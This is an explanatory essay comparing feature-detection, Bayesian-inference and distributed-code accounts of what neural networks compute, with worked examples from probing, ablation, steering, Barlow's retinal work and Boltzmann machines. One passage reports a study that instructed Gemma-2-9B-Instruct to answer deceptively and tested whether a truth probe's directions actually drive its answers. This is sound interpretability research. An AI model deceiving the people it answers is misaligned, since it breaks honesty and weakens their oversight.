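# Feature detection, inference or distributed representation: competing descriptions of what a neural network computes

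## The three descriptions and the evidence that could separate them

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic elements. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines how it does this by adjusting millions or billions of numerical settings until the outputs are good enough. Anyone with access to the network can read the values that arise inside it, but these values have no labels, and researchers describe them in three ways. In the first description, the network detects features of its input and combines them into further features. In the second, it infers the hidden causes of its input and tracks how probable each one is. In the third, the values form a learned distributed code, in which meaning belongs to whole patterns of activity.

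These descriptions conflict in some cases and are different accounts of the same arithmetic in others. Writers often set them against each other, but it takes some care to tell which case applies.

### Units, layers and training

A unit is one artificial neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

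The result *a* is the unit's activation. One common choice for *f* is the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. Another is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any sum *z* to a number between 0 and 1. With inputs of 1 and 0.5, weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5, the sum is 1, so ReLU gives 1 and the logistic function gives about 0.73.

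Units that work side by side form a layer, and their activations together form a vector, which is a point in a space with one axis per unit. In a forward pass, the input sets the activations of the first layer, these set the activations of the next, and so on up to the output. The weights stay fixed during a forward pass, but training changes them. For each example, the training procedure measures how far the output is from the desired one (the loss), works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The loss usually depends only on the outputs and doesn't specify what a unit in the middle of the network should stand for.

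Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. It starts as a learned code for the token, and every layer adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write the work of one layer as two additions:

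h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step, Attn, moves information between positions. Each position computes how much weight to give the others and takes in a weighted mix of what they hold. The MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") is a small network that works on each position separately. It has one hidden layer, usually much wider than the residual stream. Because every step is an addition, the vector at any depth equals the initial code for the token plus everything the layers have added so far. The equations leave out a rescaling step. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for each possible next token.

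### What each description claims

In a feature-detection account, an activation measures how strongly some property is present in the input. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, retells the usual story for a network that sorts pictures of animals. Early layers respond to colours and textures, middle layers to fur, eyes and ears, and the last layers to whole animals. The unit of analysis was at first the single unit. It is now more often a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed combination of units. In its strong form, the directional version treats the whole activation vector as approximately a weighted sum,

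h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

where each φ is the direction for one property and each α is the strength of that property. If the directions need only be nearly perpendicular, a layer has room for more of them than it has units, an arrangement known as superposition. The network makes an error when a detector responds to something that lacks the property, or fails to respond to something that has it.

An inferential account starts from a generative model, which is a probabilistic story of how unobserved (latent) variables produce the data. Given data *x*, Bayes' rule yields the probability of each value *z* of the latent variable:

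P(z | x) = P(x | z) P(z) / P(x)

The left-hand side is the posterior. Under the inferential description, researchers look for a probability distribution in the activations, whether one unit or a thousand carry it, and an error is a departure from the posterior. The same output can therefore be an error under the detection description but not under the inferential one. Suppose that 1% of patients have a disease, and that a test comes out positive for 90% of the ill and 9% of the healthy. A patient with a positive test then has about a 9% probability of being ill. If that patient turns out to be ill, a network that output 9% has missed a case as a disease detector but has made no inferential error.

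The classic statement of the distributed account is Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's chapter *Distributed Representations* (1986). In a local representation, each thing has its own unit, whereas a distributed representation gives each thing a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Learning about one thing therefore affects others with similar patterns. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, training changes the weights through which the chimpanzee pattern acts. Because the gorilla pattern overlaps with it, the network also raises its estimate that gorillas like onions, without an extra rule for generalising. Overlap also causes errors. When a network has to store unrelated facts, one item interferes with another. A network can also settle into a pattern that fits several stored memories at once but corresponds to nothing that ever happened.

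The three accounts overlap. A direction in activation space is a pattern over many units, so the directional version of feature detection meets most of the 1986 definition of distributed representation. The remaining dispute is whether the pattern breaks up into parts that each mean something alone and combine by addition. Hinton and colleagues warned against treating distributed codes as rivals to more abstract schemes, and called them "one way of implementing" such schemes. They described active units as standing for "microfeatures" of an item and the connections between units as plausible "microinferences", so they applied all three vocabularies to a single network. They added that the higher-level account may capture only the coarse behaviour of the mechanism underneath.

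### Two meanings of "feature"

Much confusion in this area comes from the word "feature", which is used in several senses. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines a feature as a property of the input that a person can understand and that the activations encode. For example, the token "dog" has the features "animal" and "pet". Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the activation space, such as a direction, that predicts a concept and causally affects behaviour related to that concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also includes single neurons and circuit components among the internal objects called features.

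Some influential papers use both senses of "feature" within a few pages. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from a 2020 paper by Chris Olah and colleagues on circuits in image networks, where features are sometimes parts of the network joined by weights and sometimes things in the picture, such as a cat's whiskers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends philosophers' standard remedy, which is to distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the thing inside the system that carries the information, from its content, the thing outside that it is about. "Internal feature" and "input feature" make the same distinction in plainer words.

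An experimenter may correctly locate an internal feature but misidentify what it represents. Räz gives the example of a unit in a scene classifier that responds to pictures of aeroplanes. Where a person sees a plane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Every picture that contains one contains the other, so an experimenter cannot tell from the pictures which label is correct.

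### Function, representation and training

We can ask three separate questions about a network: which function it computes (which output goes with which input), what its activations represent, and how training produced them. People often mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. Williams and colleagues point out that many algorithms can solve the same task, so success at the task doesn't show how the network solves it. Facts about training can likewise predict behaviour without showing what the activations represent. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) describe an example in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. A model trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a common string, even on tasks where frequency is irrelevant. As predicted, GPT-4, a language model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was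 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29.

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of description, which help show when two descriptions compete. The computational level covers what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution is. The algorithmic level covers which representations and steps it uses, and the level of implementation covers which physical parts carry them out. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) explains the levels with a cash register. At the computational level it adds. At the algorithmic level it might work in decimal digits or in binary, and at the level of implementation it might consist of gears or silicon. A register that turns 1011001 and 0001100 into 1100101 also adds 89 and 12 to get 101, and these two descriptions are compatible because they belong to different levels. Claims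 that the same register works in binary and that it works in decimal do compete, because both describe its algorithm.

The same holds for networks. "Its predictions match Bayes' rule" is a computational claim, and "its knowledge lies in overlapping patterns" is a claim about the code and the parts that carry it. Both can be true. But the claim that one unit stands for dogs and nothing else conflicts with the claim that the same unit takes part in the patterns for many other things. Similarly, a layer does not encode the posterior if its activations encode only surface properties that do not determine the posterior.

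The most common mistake is to infer an algorithm from a computational-level description. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) describes the temptation to conclude that a system must be running something like Bayes' rule because its behaviour fits Bayesian inference. A Bayesian model can be useful even when the system only roughly approximates it, as Ku and colleagues argue, because departures from the ideal show what an account of the mechanism has to explain. Behaviour can also contradict a computational-level claim. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4's probability judgements about logically related events did not add up as probability theory requires.

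A more radical view is that a network has no single correct decomposition. Williams and colleagues defend a version of this view, in which different ways of dividing up a network suit different purposes, just as ecologists and cell biologists divide up living things differently. This seems right about how finely to divide a network, but some descriptions can still be tested. For example, a decomposition chosen to predict the effects of an intervention can predict them wrongly.

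### Probes, ablation and steering

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that predicts a property of an input from the network's activations. To train one, the experimenter records activation vectors *h* for inputs whose property is known, such as sentences labelled true or false, and fits weights *w* and a constant *c* so that w·h + c predicts the property. High accuracy on new inputs shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists this as one of the method's main limitations, since the probe is not part of the network's own computation.

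A powerful probe may learn a property from the experimenter's labels rather than finding it in the network. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a check devised by John Hewitt and Percy Liang. They trained the same kind of probe on a control task with arbitrary labels and subtracted its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. They called the difference selectivity. A probe that learns arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones reveals little about the network.

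Experimenters have to change something in a network to find out whether the network uses it. Ablation removes a unit or a direction. For a direction *v* of length 1, the experimenter replaces the activation vector *h* with *h* − (*v*·*h*)*v* and lets the forward pass continue. Steering adds a direction, replacing *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. A common choice for *v* is the difference between the average activations for two kinds of input, such as requests a model refuses and requests it grants.

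In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared probing with ablation. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model, to answer factual statements deceptively, and applied a known probe for truth to its activations. Using a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rebuilds activations from a large dictionary of directions), they ranked directions by their weight in the probe and by their influence on the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top entries. Removing directions that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of directions that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped about 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. Some of that gap was expected, because the shared directions were chosen partly for their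 influence on the answer. A more informative result is that the directions favoured only by the probe shifted the probe's reading more than the shared ones did, but changed the model's answers much less. The experiment covers one model and one main probe.

Decoding can mislead in other ways. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports on two models trained on both images and text. In Chameleon-7B, probes could distinguish spatial from symbolic tasks equally well at every layer, but interventions had an effect only in a limited range of layers. In BAGEL, probes could distinguish the tasks only in certain layers, and intervening along a single direction had no effect even there. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that researchers should use probes to generate hypotheses and then test them by intervention.

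Interventions also have limits. A network may hold the same information in several places, so an ablation that has no effect does not prove that the network doesn't use that information. A steering vector that works may act on several internal features at once, or through a route the network does not normally use. Barez and colleagues therefore treat successful steering as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation of the mechanism.

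### Five tests

The table lists what each description predicts for five kinds of experiment. It separates the older version of feature detection, in which each feature has one unit, from the version in which features are directions, because their predictions differ.

| Test | Feature detection | Probabilistic inference | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are single units special? | One unit per feature: yes. Directions: only where the network's operations favour the unit axes | No prediction; one unit or many can carry a probability | No; each unit takes part in many patterns |
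| Does the code survive a change of axes? | One unit per feature: no. Directions: yes, if they turn with the axes | Yes; the same distribution is still readable | Yes; a rotation leaves distances and angles between patterns unchanged |
| Do activations track a posterior fixed in advance? | Not required; a detector's strength need not be a probability | Yes, including on inputs not used to fit the probe | Not required |
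| Does intervention have the predicted effect? | Removing a feature changes behaviour tied to that property and little else | Replacing one belief by another changes the output to what Bayes' rule gives for the new belief | Changing part of a pattern has graded effects that spread to similar items |
| Do retrained networks agree? | They contain the same features, perhaps in different places | They carry the same posterior, in whatever code | Their patterns stand in similar relations; single units differ |

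Whether individual units are special depends partly on the operations applied to them. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so rotating the axes first changes the result. Take the sums (1, −1). ReLU gives (1, 0), and a quarter-turn anticlockwise then gives (0, 1). With the quarter-turn first, the sums become (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The units in the hidden layer of an MLP therefore form a privileged basis, a set of axes that the network's own operations treat differently from others. The residual stream has no such axes in principle. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves for a transformer that one can rotate the residual stream and adjust the neighbouring weights to match without changing the outputs. Any special units there would have to be explained by training, which may in fact produce them. According to *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), a privileged basis does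 emerge in practice, and earlier work traces it to Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent whose updates depend on the choice of axes.

The test for a posterior requires the generative model to be fixed in advance, because an experimenter who chooses it afterwards can often find one that fits the activations. The clean procedure is to generate the data from a known process, compute the correct posterior for every input with Bayes' rule, and only then examine the activations. Even a positive result needs careful interpretation. To predict the next token well, a model has to keep whatever information in the earlier text bears on the later text, and Ku and colleagues note that for some data the posterior is a sufficient summary of that information. A network that predicts such data well is therefore likely to encode the equivalent of the posterior, however it was computed. An intervention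 provides stronger evidence if it moves the network from one belief to another and produces the output that Bayes' rule gives for the new belief.

Researchers can retrain a model from different random starting weights to see what stays the same. Barez and colleagues find fair support for the view that separately trained models develop recurring algorithms, and weaker support for the view that their internal representations converge. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives one reason the comparison is difficult. Across nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, the residual streams differed by what looked like a random rotation. A dictionary of directions learned from one copy failed completely on another. After a single corrective rotation, it accounted for 85% to 99% of the variance in the other copy's activations, but a measure of whether the same directions were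 active on the same inputs rose only to between 0.25 and 0.44. The copies seem to share a geometry, but it is less clear that they share a list of features. A random rotation is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the Adam optimizer creates special axes, unless only a few of them stand out.

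## A single unit as a detector and as a Bayesian reasoner

A single unit is the smallest system that researchers have described both as a feature detector and as performing probabilistic inference. The feature detector description grew out of recordings from nerve cells in the 1950s. The inference description rests on a short derivation in a 1983 computer vision paper, which shows that a common type of artificial unit has the same formula as Bayes' rule.

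### Detectors in the frog's eye

Early physiologists studied the retina mainly with small spots of light, and sorted its cells by whether they responded when the spot came on, went off, or both. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) suspected that this classification could be accurate and still mislead, because the eye might respond to patterns that a spot of light does not contain. They placed a frog in front of an aluminium hemisphere, moved objects across its inner surface with magnets, and recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve. Each fibre carries the output of one ganglion cell, which receives signals from many thousands of light receptors through a layer of intermediate cells.

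Lettvin and colleagues looked for the stimulus that produced the most activity in a fibre, and then for the aspect of it that mattered, so that changing everything else made little difference. This procedure also serves as a definition of a detector. They found four main types of fibre, which respond to sharp contrast, small convex shapes, moving edges and dimming. All four work almost independently of the general light level.

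The convexity detectors were the most selective. A typical one covered about 7° of the visual field. It did not respond when a dark square 8° wide crossed the field edge first, but it responded well when the square moved corner first. A colour photograph of flowers and grass, waved in front of the eye, had no effect. The detector responded very strongly to a fly-sized object moving across the photograph, but not when the experimenters fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

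The tests do not fully support that name. A frog will leap at any small thing that moves like an insect, so the fibre may respond to small, dark, moving objects in general, much as the scene classifier in Räz's example may respond to shiny tubes rather than aeroplanes. The types also overlap, since some convexity detectors responded well to edges that were only slightly curved. Lettvin and colleagues described the cells by what they seem to detect partly because a full account of a cell's response would have to cover every sequence of light patterns in its field, more than any experiment could test.

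### Firing rate as a degree of certainty

A good detector also must not respond when a stimulus shares only some features with its pattern. In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, Barlow (1969) considered this the central puzzle of pattern recognition. For cells in the rabbit's retina that respond to movement in one direction, he and W. R. Levick had proposed a veto rule, under which the cell fires if any input in one set is active and no input in a second, inhibitory set is. But real cells respond in degrees, and a logical rule with only two outcomes doesn't explain what the strength of a response means.

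Barlow suggested that a cell's firing rate measures how certain it is that the cell's pattern is present. He calculated this certainty with the logic of a significance test. Suppose that under steady light a cell's receptors absorb an average of 10 quanta of light per unit of time, and that they now absorb 20. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent random events, gives a probability of about 0.0035 for a count of 20 or more if the light has not changed. Barlow took the negative logarithm of this probability as the signal, about 2.5 in base 10, so the signal gets stronger as the count becomes less compatible with unchanged light.

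This quantity is not a posterior, because Barlow deliberately left out the prior. If a brighter light would deliver 20 quanta on average, a count of exactly 20 is about 48 times as probable under the brighter light as under the old one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the light has brightened is then 98% if it brightens half the time, but 32% if it brightens one time in a hundred. Barlow's signal is 2.5 in both cases. Someone walking through a dark house who has to decide whether a swing door is closed should consider how often it is closed and how bad a collision would be. Barlow held that these are not problems for the eye, which need only supply the probability of the sensory events under each hypothesis.

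Barlow then compared the calculated curves with the responses of two ganglion cells in a cat. Both the real cells and the ideal ones gave steeper curves at higher light levels, but only the real cells levelled off, at around 100 impulses per second. The comparison is loose, and he conceded that the choice of the negative logarithm was arbitrary. Still, he derived the prediction from a model of light absorption before comparing it with the cells, unlike many who later made claims about Bayesian brains.

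Barlow turned these ideas into a general doctrine in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972). Information Philosopher's web page *Horace Barlow* reprints its five "dogmas". The first is that a description of what single cells do and how they influence one another is enough to explain how the nervous system functions. The second is that sensory systems represent the stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. The third is that experience and development match each neuron's trigger feature to patterns that recur in the input. The fourth is that perception corresponds to the activity of a small number of high-level neurons, each standing for an event about as complex as those we have words for. The fifth is that a high firing rate corresponds to high certainty that the trigger feature is present.

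The fourth dogma describes something close to a local representation, and the fifth gives the activations a probabilistic meaning, so Barlow combined detection and inference in the same cell. David Marr agreed that nothing else in the brain observes the cells' activity, but he objected that the first dogma leaves out the computational level. A complete record of the convexity detectors would not explain why a frog needs to find small moving objects or how best to find them.

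### Bayes' rule in the form of a unit

Hinton and Sejnowski (1983), in *Optimal Perceptual Inference*, supplied a computational account of one kind of artificial unit. Let *h* be a hypothesis that is either true or false, such as "there is an edge here", and let *c* be a cue that is present. Bayes' rule gives

P(h | c) = P(h) P(c | h) / [P(h) P(c | h) + P(not h) P(c | not h)]

Dividing the top and the bottom by P(h) P(c | h) turns this into

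P(h | c) = 1 / (1 + [P(not h) P(c | not h)] / [P(h) P(c | h)])

The fraction inside the brackets is a positive number, so we can write it as exp(−z), with

z = ln[P(h) / P(not h)] + ln[P(c | h) / P(c | not h)]

The posterior is then 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the logistic function of *z*. The first term of *z* is the prior log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the hypothesis's probability to its negation's before any evidence arrives. The second is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the cue occurs when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. A logistic unit computes this posterior exactly if its bias equals the prior log-odds and its weight on the cue equals the log likelihood ratio. In older terms, the unit has a threshold that its input must exceed. This threshold is minus the prior log-odds, so an improbable hypothesis has a high threshold.

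Further cues add further terms, provided that they are independent of one another both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Take a hypothesis with a prior probability of 0.1 and two such cues, with likelihood ratios of 8 and 3. When both are present,

z = −2.197 + 2.079 + 1.099 = 0.981

and the logistic function gives 0.727. Neither cue alone would raise the probability above one half.

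Described as a detector, this unit responds to a combination of two input features, with a bias that keeps its activation low unless the evidence is strong. The inferential description adds that, if the activation is 0.727 when both cues occur, the hypothesis should be true in 72.7% of those cases. This is a stronger requirement than ranking likely cases above unlikely ones. Doubling the bias and both weights would preserve the ranking of all inputs, but it would raise the activation here to 0.877, which is too high.

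### Absent cues and symmetric weights

The simple formula has a defect that Hinton and Sejnowski repair. A cue that is absent contributes nothing to the sum, although its absence is often evidence too. Suppose the stronger cue occurs in 80% of cases where the hypothesis is true and 10% where it is false. Its absence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, which should lower the probability. The repair is to put the effect of absence into the bias, as if every cue were missing, and to add the same amount back to the weight so that it cancels when the cue is present. The weight becomes

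w = ln[P(c | h) / P(c | not h)] − ln[P(no c | h) / P(no c | not h)]

The stronger cue's weight is 2.079 + 1.504, which gives 3.584 when the terms are added before rounding. If the weaker cue occurs in 60% of cases where the hypothesis is true and 20% of cases where it is false, its weight is 1.792, and the bias falls to −4.394. The table compares the results.

| Cues present | Simple weights | Repaired weights (exact posterior) |
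|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.727 | 0.727 |
| Stronger only | 0.471 | 0.308 |
| Weaker only | 0.250 | 0.069 |
| Neither | 0.100 | 0.012 |

The same repair solves a second problem. In a network of hypotheses that support one another, each is evidence for the other, and the mathematics below requires the weight between two units to be the same in both directions. Simple weights don't satisfy this. In the example, the weight from the stronger cue to the hypothesis is 2.08, while the corresponding weight from the hypothesis to the cue would be 2.97. The repaired weight is 3.58 either way, because it equals

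ln[P(c and h) P(neither) / (P(c without h) P(h without c))]

and this expression does not change when *c* and *h* trade places.

### When the cues depend on each other

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose two cues each have a likelihood ratio of 8 and always occur together, as two camera pixels might if they record the same spot. The second cue then adds no information, but a unit that sums both log ratios counts the same evidence twice. It reaches −2.197 + 2.079 + 2.079 = 1.961, or a probability of 0.877. The correct calculation uses the ratio once and gives 0.471, so the hypothesis is slightly more likely to be false than true.

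A better choice of weights removes the error. If the cues are always present or absent together, only the sum of their weights matters. A unit can split the required total equally, put all of it on one cue, or use a large positive weight and a large negative one that nearly cancel. All these units compute the same posterior unless one cue appears without the other, which never happened in training. An experimenter therefore cannot infer the strength of a piece of evidence from a single trained weight, because the right value for that weight depends on the other weights and on how the cues vary together.

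Hinton and Sejnowski considered the independence assumption typically a poor approximation for large sets of interdependent hypotheses. They proposed searching for the weights that best fit the probabilities overall. A single unit cannot capture some dependencies, whatever its weights. If a hypothesis is true when exactly one of two cues is present and false otherwise, no weighted sum gives the right answer for all four combinations, and the network needs more units between the cues and the hypothesis.

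### Stochastic units and the energy of a network

In a picture, the most plausible reading of one part depends on the readings of the others, so the network has to evaluate combinations of hypotheses. Hinton and Sejnowski gave each hypothesis a unit *i* with a state *sᵢ* that is either 1 (accepted) or 0 (rejected). They then assigned every combination of states a single number, its energy. In the modern notation of Hinton (2007), in *Boltzmann Machines*, this is

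E = −Σᵢ bᵢsᵢ − Σᵢ﹤ⱼ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

where *bᵢ* is the bias of unit *i* and *wᵢⱼ* the weight between units *i* and *j*. A positive weight lowers the energy when both units are on, and a negative one raises it. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, interpret the weights as weak constraints: a good solution may violate some of them, but each violation has a cost. Low energy means that the hypotheses fit the input and one another.

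With symmetric weights, switching one unit on lowers the energy by exactly that unit's total input, so a unit can make its decision from the signals that reach it. The simplest rule is to turn on whenever the total input is positive, but a network that follows it can get stuck. Take two units that each have a bias of −1 and share a weight of 3. The energy is 0 with both off, 1 with one on and −1 with both on. If both start off, each has an input of −1 and stays off, although turning both on would be better. The remedy is to turn each unit on with probability

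p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T))

where *z* is its total input and *T* is a "temperature" that sets how random the choice is. At a temperature of 1, a unit in the example turns on 27% of the time despite its negative input. The other then has an input of 2 and turns on with a probability of 88%. After many updates the network settles into a Boltzmann distribution, in which each combination of states has a probability proportional to exp(−E/T). In the example, both units are on 61% of the time and both off 22% of the time.

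A logistic unit of this sort represents probabilities differently from one that outputs 0.727. Its state at any moment is either 0 or 1, and it represents a probability by how often it is on. Hinton and Sejnowski point out that an observer needs time to read such a probability. If one unit is on 100 times a second and another 90 times, the expected difference between them over a tenth of a second is only one event. The network can use these probabilities without reading them. A unit that copies the state of another acquires the same probability at once, even though neither stores it explicitly as a number.

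An experiment that records a single snapshot of the activations may therefore miss the belief. The states over time can also express more than a list of separate probabilities. Hinton and Sejnowski's example is the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that people can see in either of two orientations. A stochastic network can alternate between the two sets of hypotheses, accepting one complete set at a time. If each unit instead outputs its average, every hypothesis gets 0.5, and the outputs no longer show which hypotheses belong together.

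### How the weights are learned

The learning rule of the Boltzmann machine, as this network is called, adjusts the weights until the network left to itself produces the same patterns as its environment, with the same probabilities. In the first phase, the experimenter fixes the "visible" units to an example from the data, lets the remaining "hidden" units settle, and records how often each pair of units is on together. In the second, the network runs freely and the experimenter records the same frequencies. Each weight then changes by

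Δwᵢⱼ = ε(⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩data − ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩model)

where the angle brackets stand for averages and ε is a small step size. If two units are on together more often with the data than without it, the weight between them rises.

The rule recovers the repaired weight when applied to the hypothesis and the stronger cue from the earlier example, with both units visible. The two occur together in 8% of cases. A network with a weight of zero and biases that match their separate frequencies would turn both on in only 1.7% of cases, so the rule increases the weight. The weight stops growing at 3.58, with the biases adjusted to match, because the network then turns both units on in 8% of cases. Each change depends only on the behaviour of two units, but the rule reduces an overall measure of the difference between the network's distribution and that of the data.

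Hidden units are the network's latent variables, and they let it capture regularities that direct connections between visible units cannot express. Ackley and colleagues tested this with an "encoder" problem. Two groups of four visible units, connected to each other only through two hidden units, had to match in which one of their four units was on. The network found a solution in all 250 runs, after a median of 110 learning cycles. It gave each of the four possibilities its own combination of on and off states in the two hidden units. With eight possibilities and three hidden units, 16 of 20 runs found all eight combinations within 4,000 cycles.

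These small networks complicate the idea that one unit stands for one hypothesis. Each hidden unit is on for two of the four possibilities, and there are 24 ways to assign the four on-off combinations to the possibilities. One could describe a hidden unit as a detector for "the first or the third" or as a hypothesis with that content, but each individual possibility corresponds to a pattern over both units. Ackley and colleagues called these patterns distributed representations, so their network performs probabilistic inference with a distributed code. They also admitted that the algorithm was very slow. Hinton later explained that large networks take a long time to settle and that the difference between two noisy averages is a noisy estimate of how the weights should change.

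### Separate networks for recognition and generation

A Boltzmann machine uses the same symmetric weights to produce data and to infer their causes. In *The Helmholtz Machine* (1995), Peter Dayan, Hinton, Radford Neal and Richard Zemel used a separate network for each task. The generative network runs from the top down, drawing values for the latent variables and producing data from them. The recognition network runs from the bottom up and estimates in one pass which latent values could have produced the data.

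The wake-sleep algorithm, which Hinton, Dayan, Brendan Frey and Neal published in the same year, trains each network using the other's output. In the wake phase, the recognition network infers causes for real data, and the algorithm adjusts the generative weights to make those data more probable given the inferred causes. In the sleep phase, the generative network generates data whose causes are known, and the algorithm adjusts the recognition weights to recover those causes from the data.

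The standard recognition network trades accuracy for speed by sampling each unit in a layer independently, given the layer below. Suppose wet grass is equally likely to come from rain or a sprinkler, and almost never from both. The correct posterior puts nearly all its weight on exactly one cause. Two independent units, each with a probability of 0.5, would turn on together a quarter of the time and both stay off another quarter. The two descriptions are compatible here, because the network consists of ordinary bottom-up detectors and still approximates a posterior. The generative network defines the correct posterior, against which one can measure the detectors' errors.

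### The objection that any unit is Bayesian

The logistic formula by itself shows very little about whether a unit performs inference. Consider a unit with an arbitrary bias of 0.2 and weights of 1.5 and −0.7. It computes the exact posterior in a world where the hypothesis has a prior of 0.715 and the two cues are independent given the hypothesis. In this world, the cues occur 82% and 33% of the time when the hypothesis is true, and each occurs half the time when it is false. We can construct such a world for any logistic unit with binary inputs, including one with random weights that has never been trained. Each unit has infinitely many such worlds, because we can choose how often each cue occurs when the hypothesis is false. The claim that a unit is Bayesian therefore cannot be tested until someone specifies the world.

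Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, from the 1940s, extends the point from units to decisions. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. Under fairly general conditions, every admissible rule is the best one for some prior, or a limit of such rules. If a series of choices follows an admissible rule, an observer can therefore usually find a prior that justifies them. Different priors can also justify the same choices if errors are weighted differently. A prior of 0.1 with misses and false alarms weighted equally leads to the same choices as a prior of 0.5 with false alarms weighted nine times as heavily as misses.

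*Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), by Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis, is a critique of Bayesian psychology that centers on this flexibility. Bowers and Davis argued that researchers can alter priors, likelihoods and cost functions after seeing the data, which makes their models hard to refute, and that simpler non-Bayesian models often predict the data equally well. They considered the evidence for the brain even weaker, because mathematicians had shown how populations of neurons could compute in a Bayesian way but hardly anyone had shown that they do.

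Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater, Dennis Norris and Alexandre Pouget replied in the same year that the critics had misdescribed the aim of Bayesian modelling. Most Bayesian models belong to Marr's computational level and do not imply that people or neurons carry out Bayes' rule step by step. The general framework is not a testable hypothesis, but each specific model is. This is a fair defence of Bayesian models of behaviour, but not of claims about what activations represent.

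Another reply is to measure the prior independently. Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum (2006) took the distributions of quantities such as human life spans and film takings from public records, then asked people to predict a total from a partial figure. The average answers came close to what Bayes' rule gives for those distributions. Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei (2008) found that people who each remembered only a few examples could produce similar averages. Measuring the prior in advance meant that researchers could no longer adjust it, but it didn't show what any one person had computed.

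In an artificial network, the experimenter can control the world and inspect the mechanism, and so can answer the as-if objection by fixing the generative model before looking at the activations. The unit with weights of 1.5 and −0.7 then fails as a Bayesian reasoner in the world of the two cues, where the correct weights are 3.58 and 1.79. The experimenter can also predict how the unit should change when the world does. If the prior rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the cues keep their likelihoods, retraining should raise the bias by 2.197 and leave the weights alone, and the unit should then output 0.96 when both cues are present.

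Even so, it would be unsurprising if a single output unit succeeded, because a standard loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label, is lowest on average when the output equals the posterior. A unit that has the right cues and can represent the posterior will approach it if training works. The same procedure is more informative when the training labels do not include the latent variable, as in later experiments on transformers that were trained only to predict the next symbol generated by a known hidden process.

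## A small network that learns a distributed code

The experimenter decides what a network's output units stand for, but what its hidden units represent depends on training. In 1986 Hinton and colleagues argued that overlapping patterns of activity over many such units are often a better code than one unit per thing. That year Hinton also trained a small network on facts about two families, and it developed patterns of this kind.

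### Generalisation, new concepts and recall

In the chimpanzee and onion example, learning one new fact about chimpanzees changes a network's predictions about gorillas. Hinton and colleagues add that later facts can correct these predictions if part of each ape's pattern is the same for all apes and the rest distinguishes one ape from another.

Suppose that each part consists of three units, and that an output unit adds up its weighted inputs to estimate whether an animal likes onions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. All weights start at zero. Training only on the fact that chimpanzees like onions raises all six active weights equally. Half of the total then comes from the shared units, so the estimate for gorillas is 0.5. If training also covers gibbons and orangutans, the estimate for gorillas settles at 0.25 if both dislike onions and at 0.75 if both like them. A network with one unit per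 animal needs an additional mechanism to generalize in this way, such as activation that spreads from the chimpanzee unit to similar animals' units.

New concepts are also easier to add. A local scheme needs a spare unit that already has suitable connections. If a million units are each connected at random to ten thousand others, the chance that at least one unit connects to a particular set of six is about one in a million. A distributed scheme needs no spare unit, because small changes to many weights can make a new pattern stable. Such changes can also gradually split one pattern into two variants, so a new concept doesn't have to be introduced at a single moment. Choosing the new pattern is difficult, because a random one would have the wrong effects elsewhere, and correcting them would take large weight changes that disrupt other knowledge.

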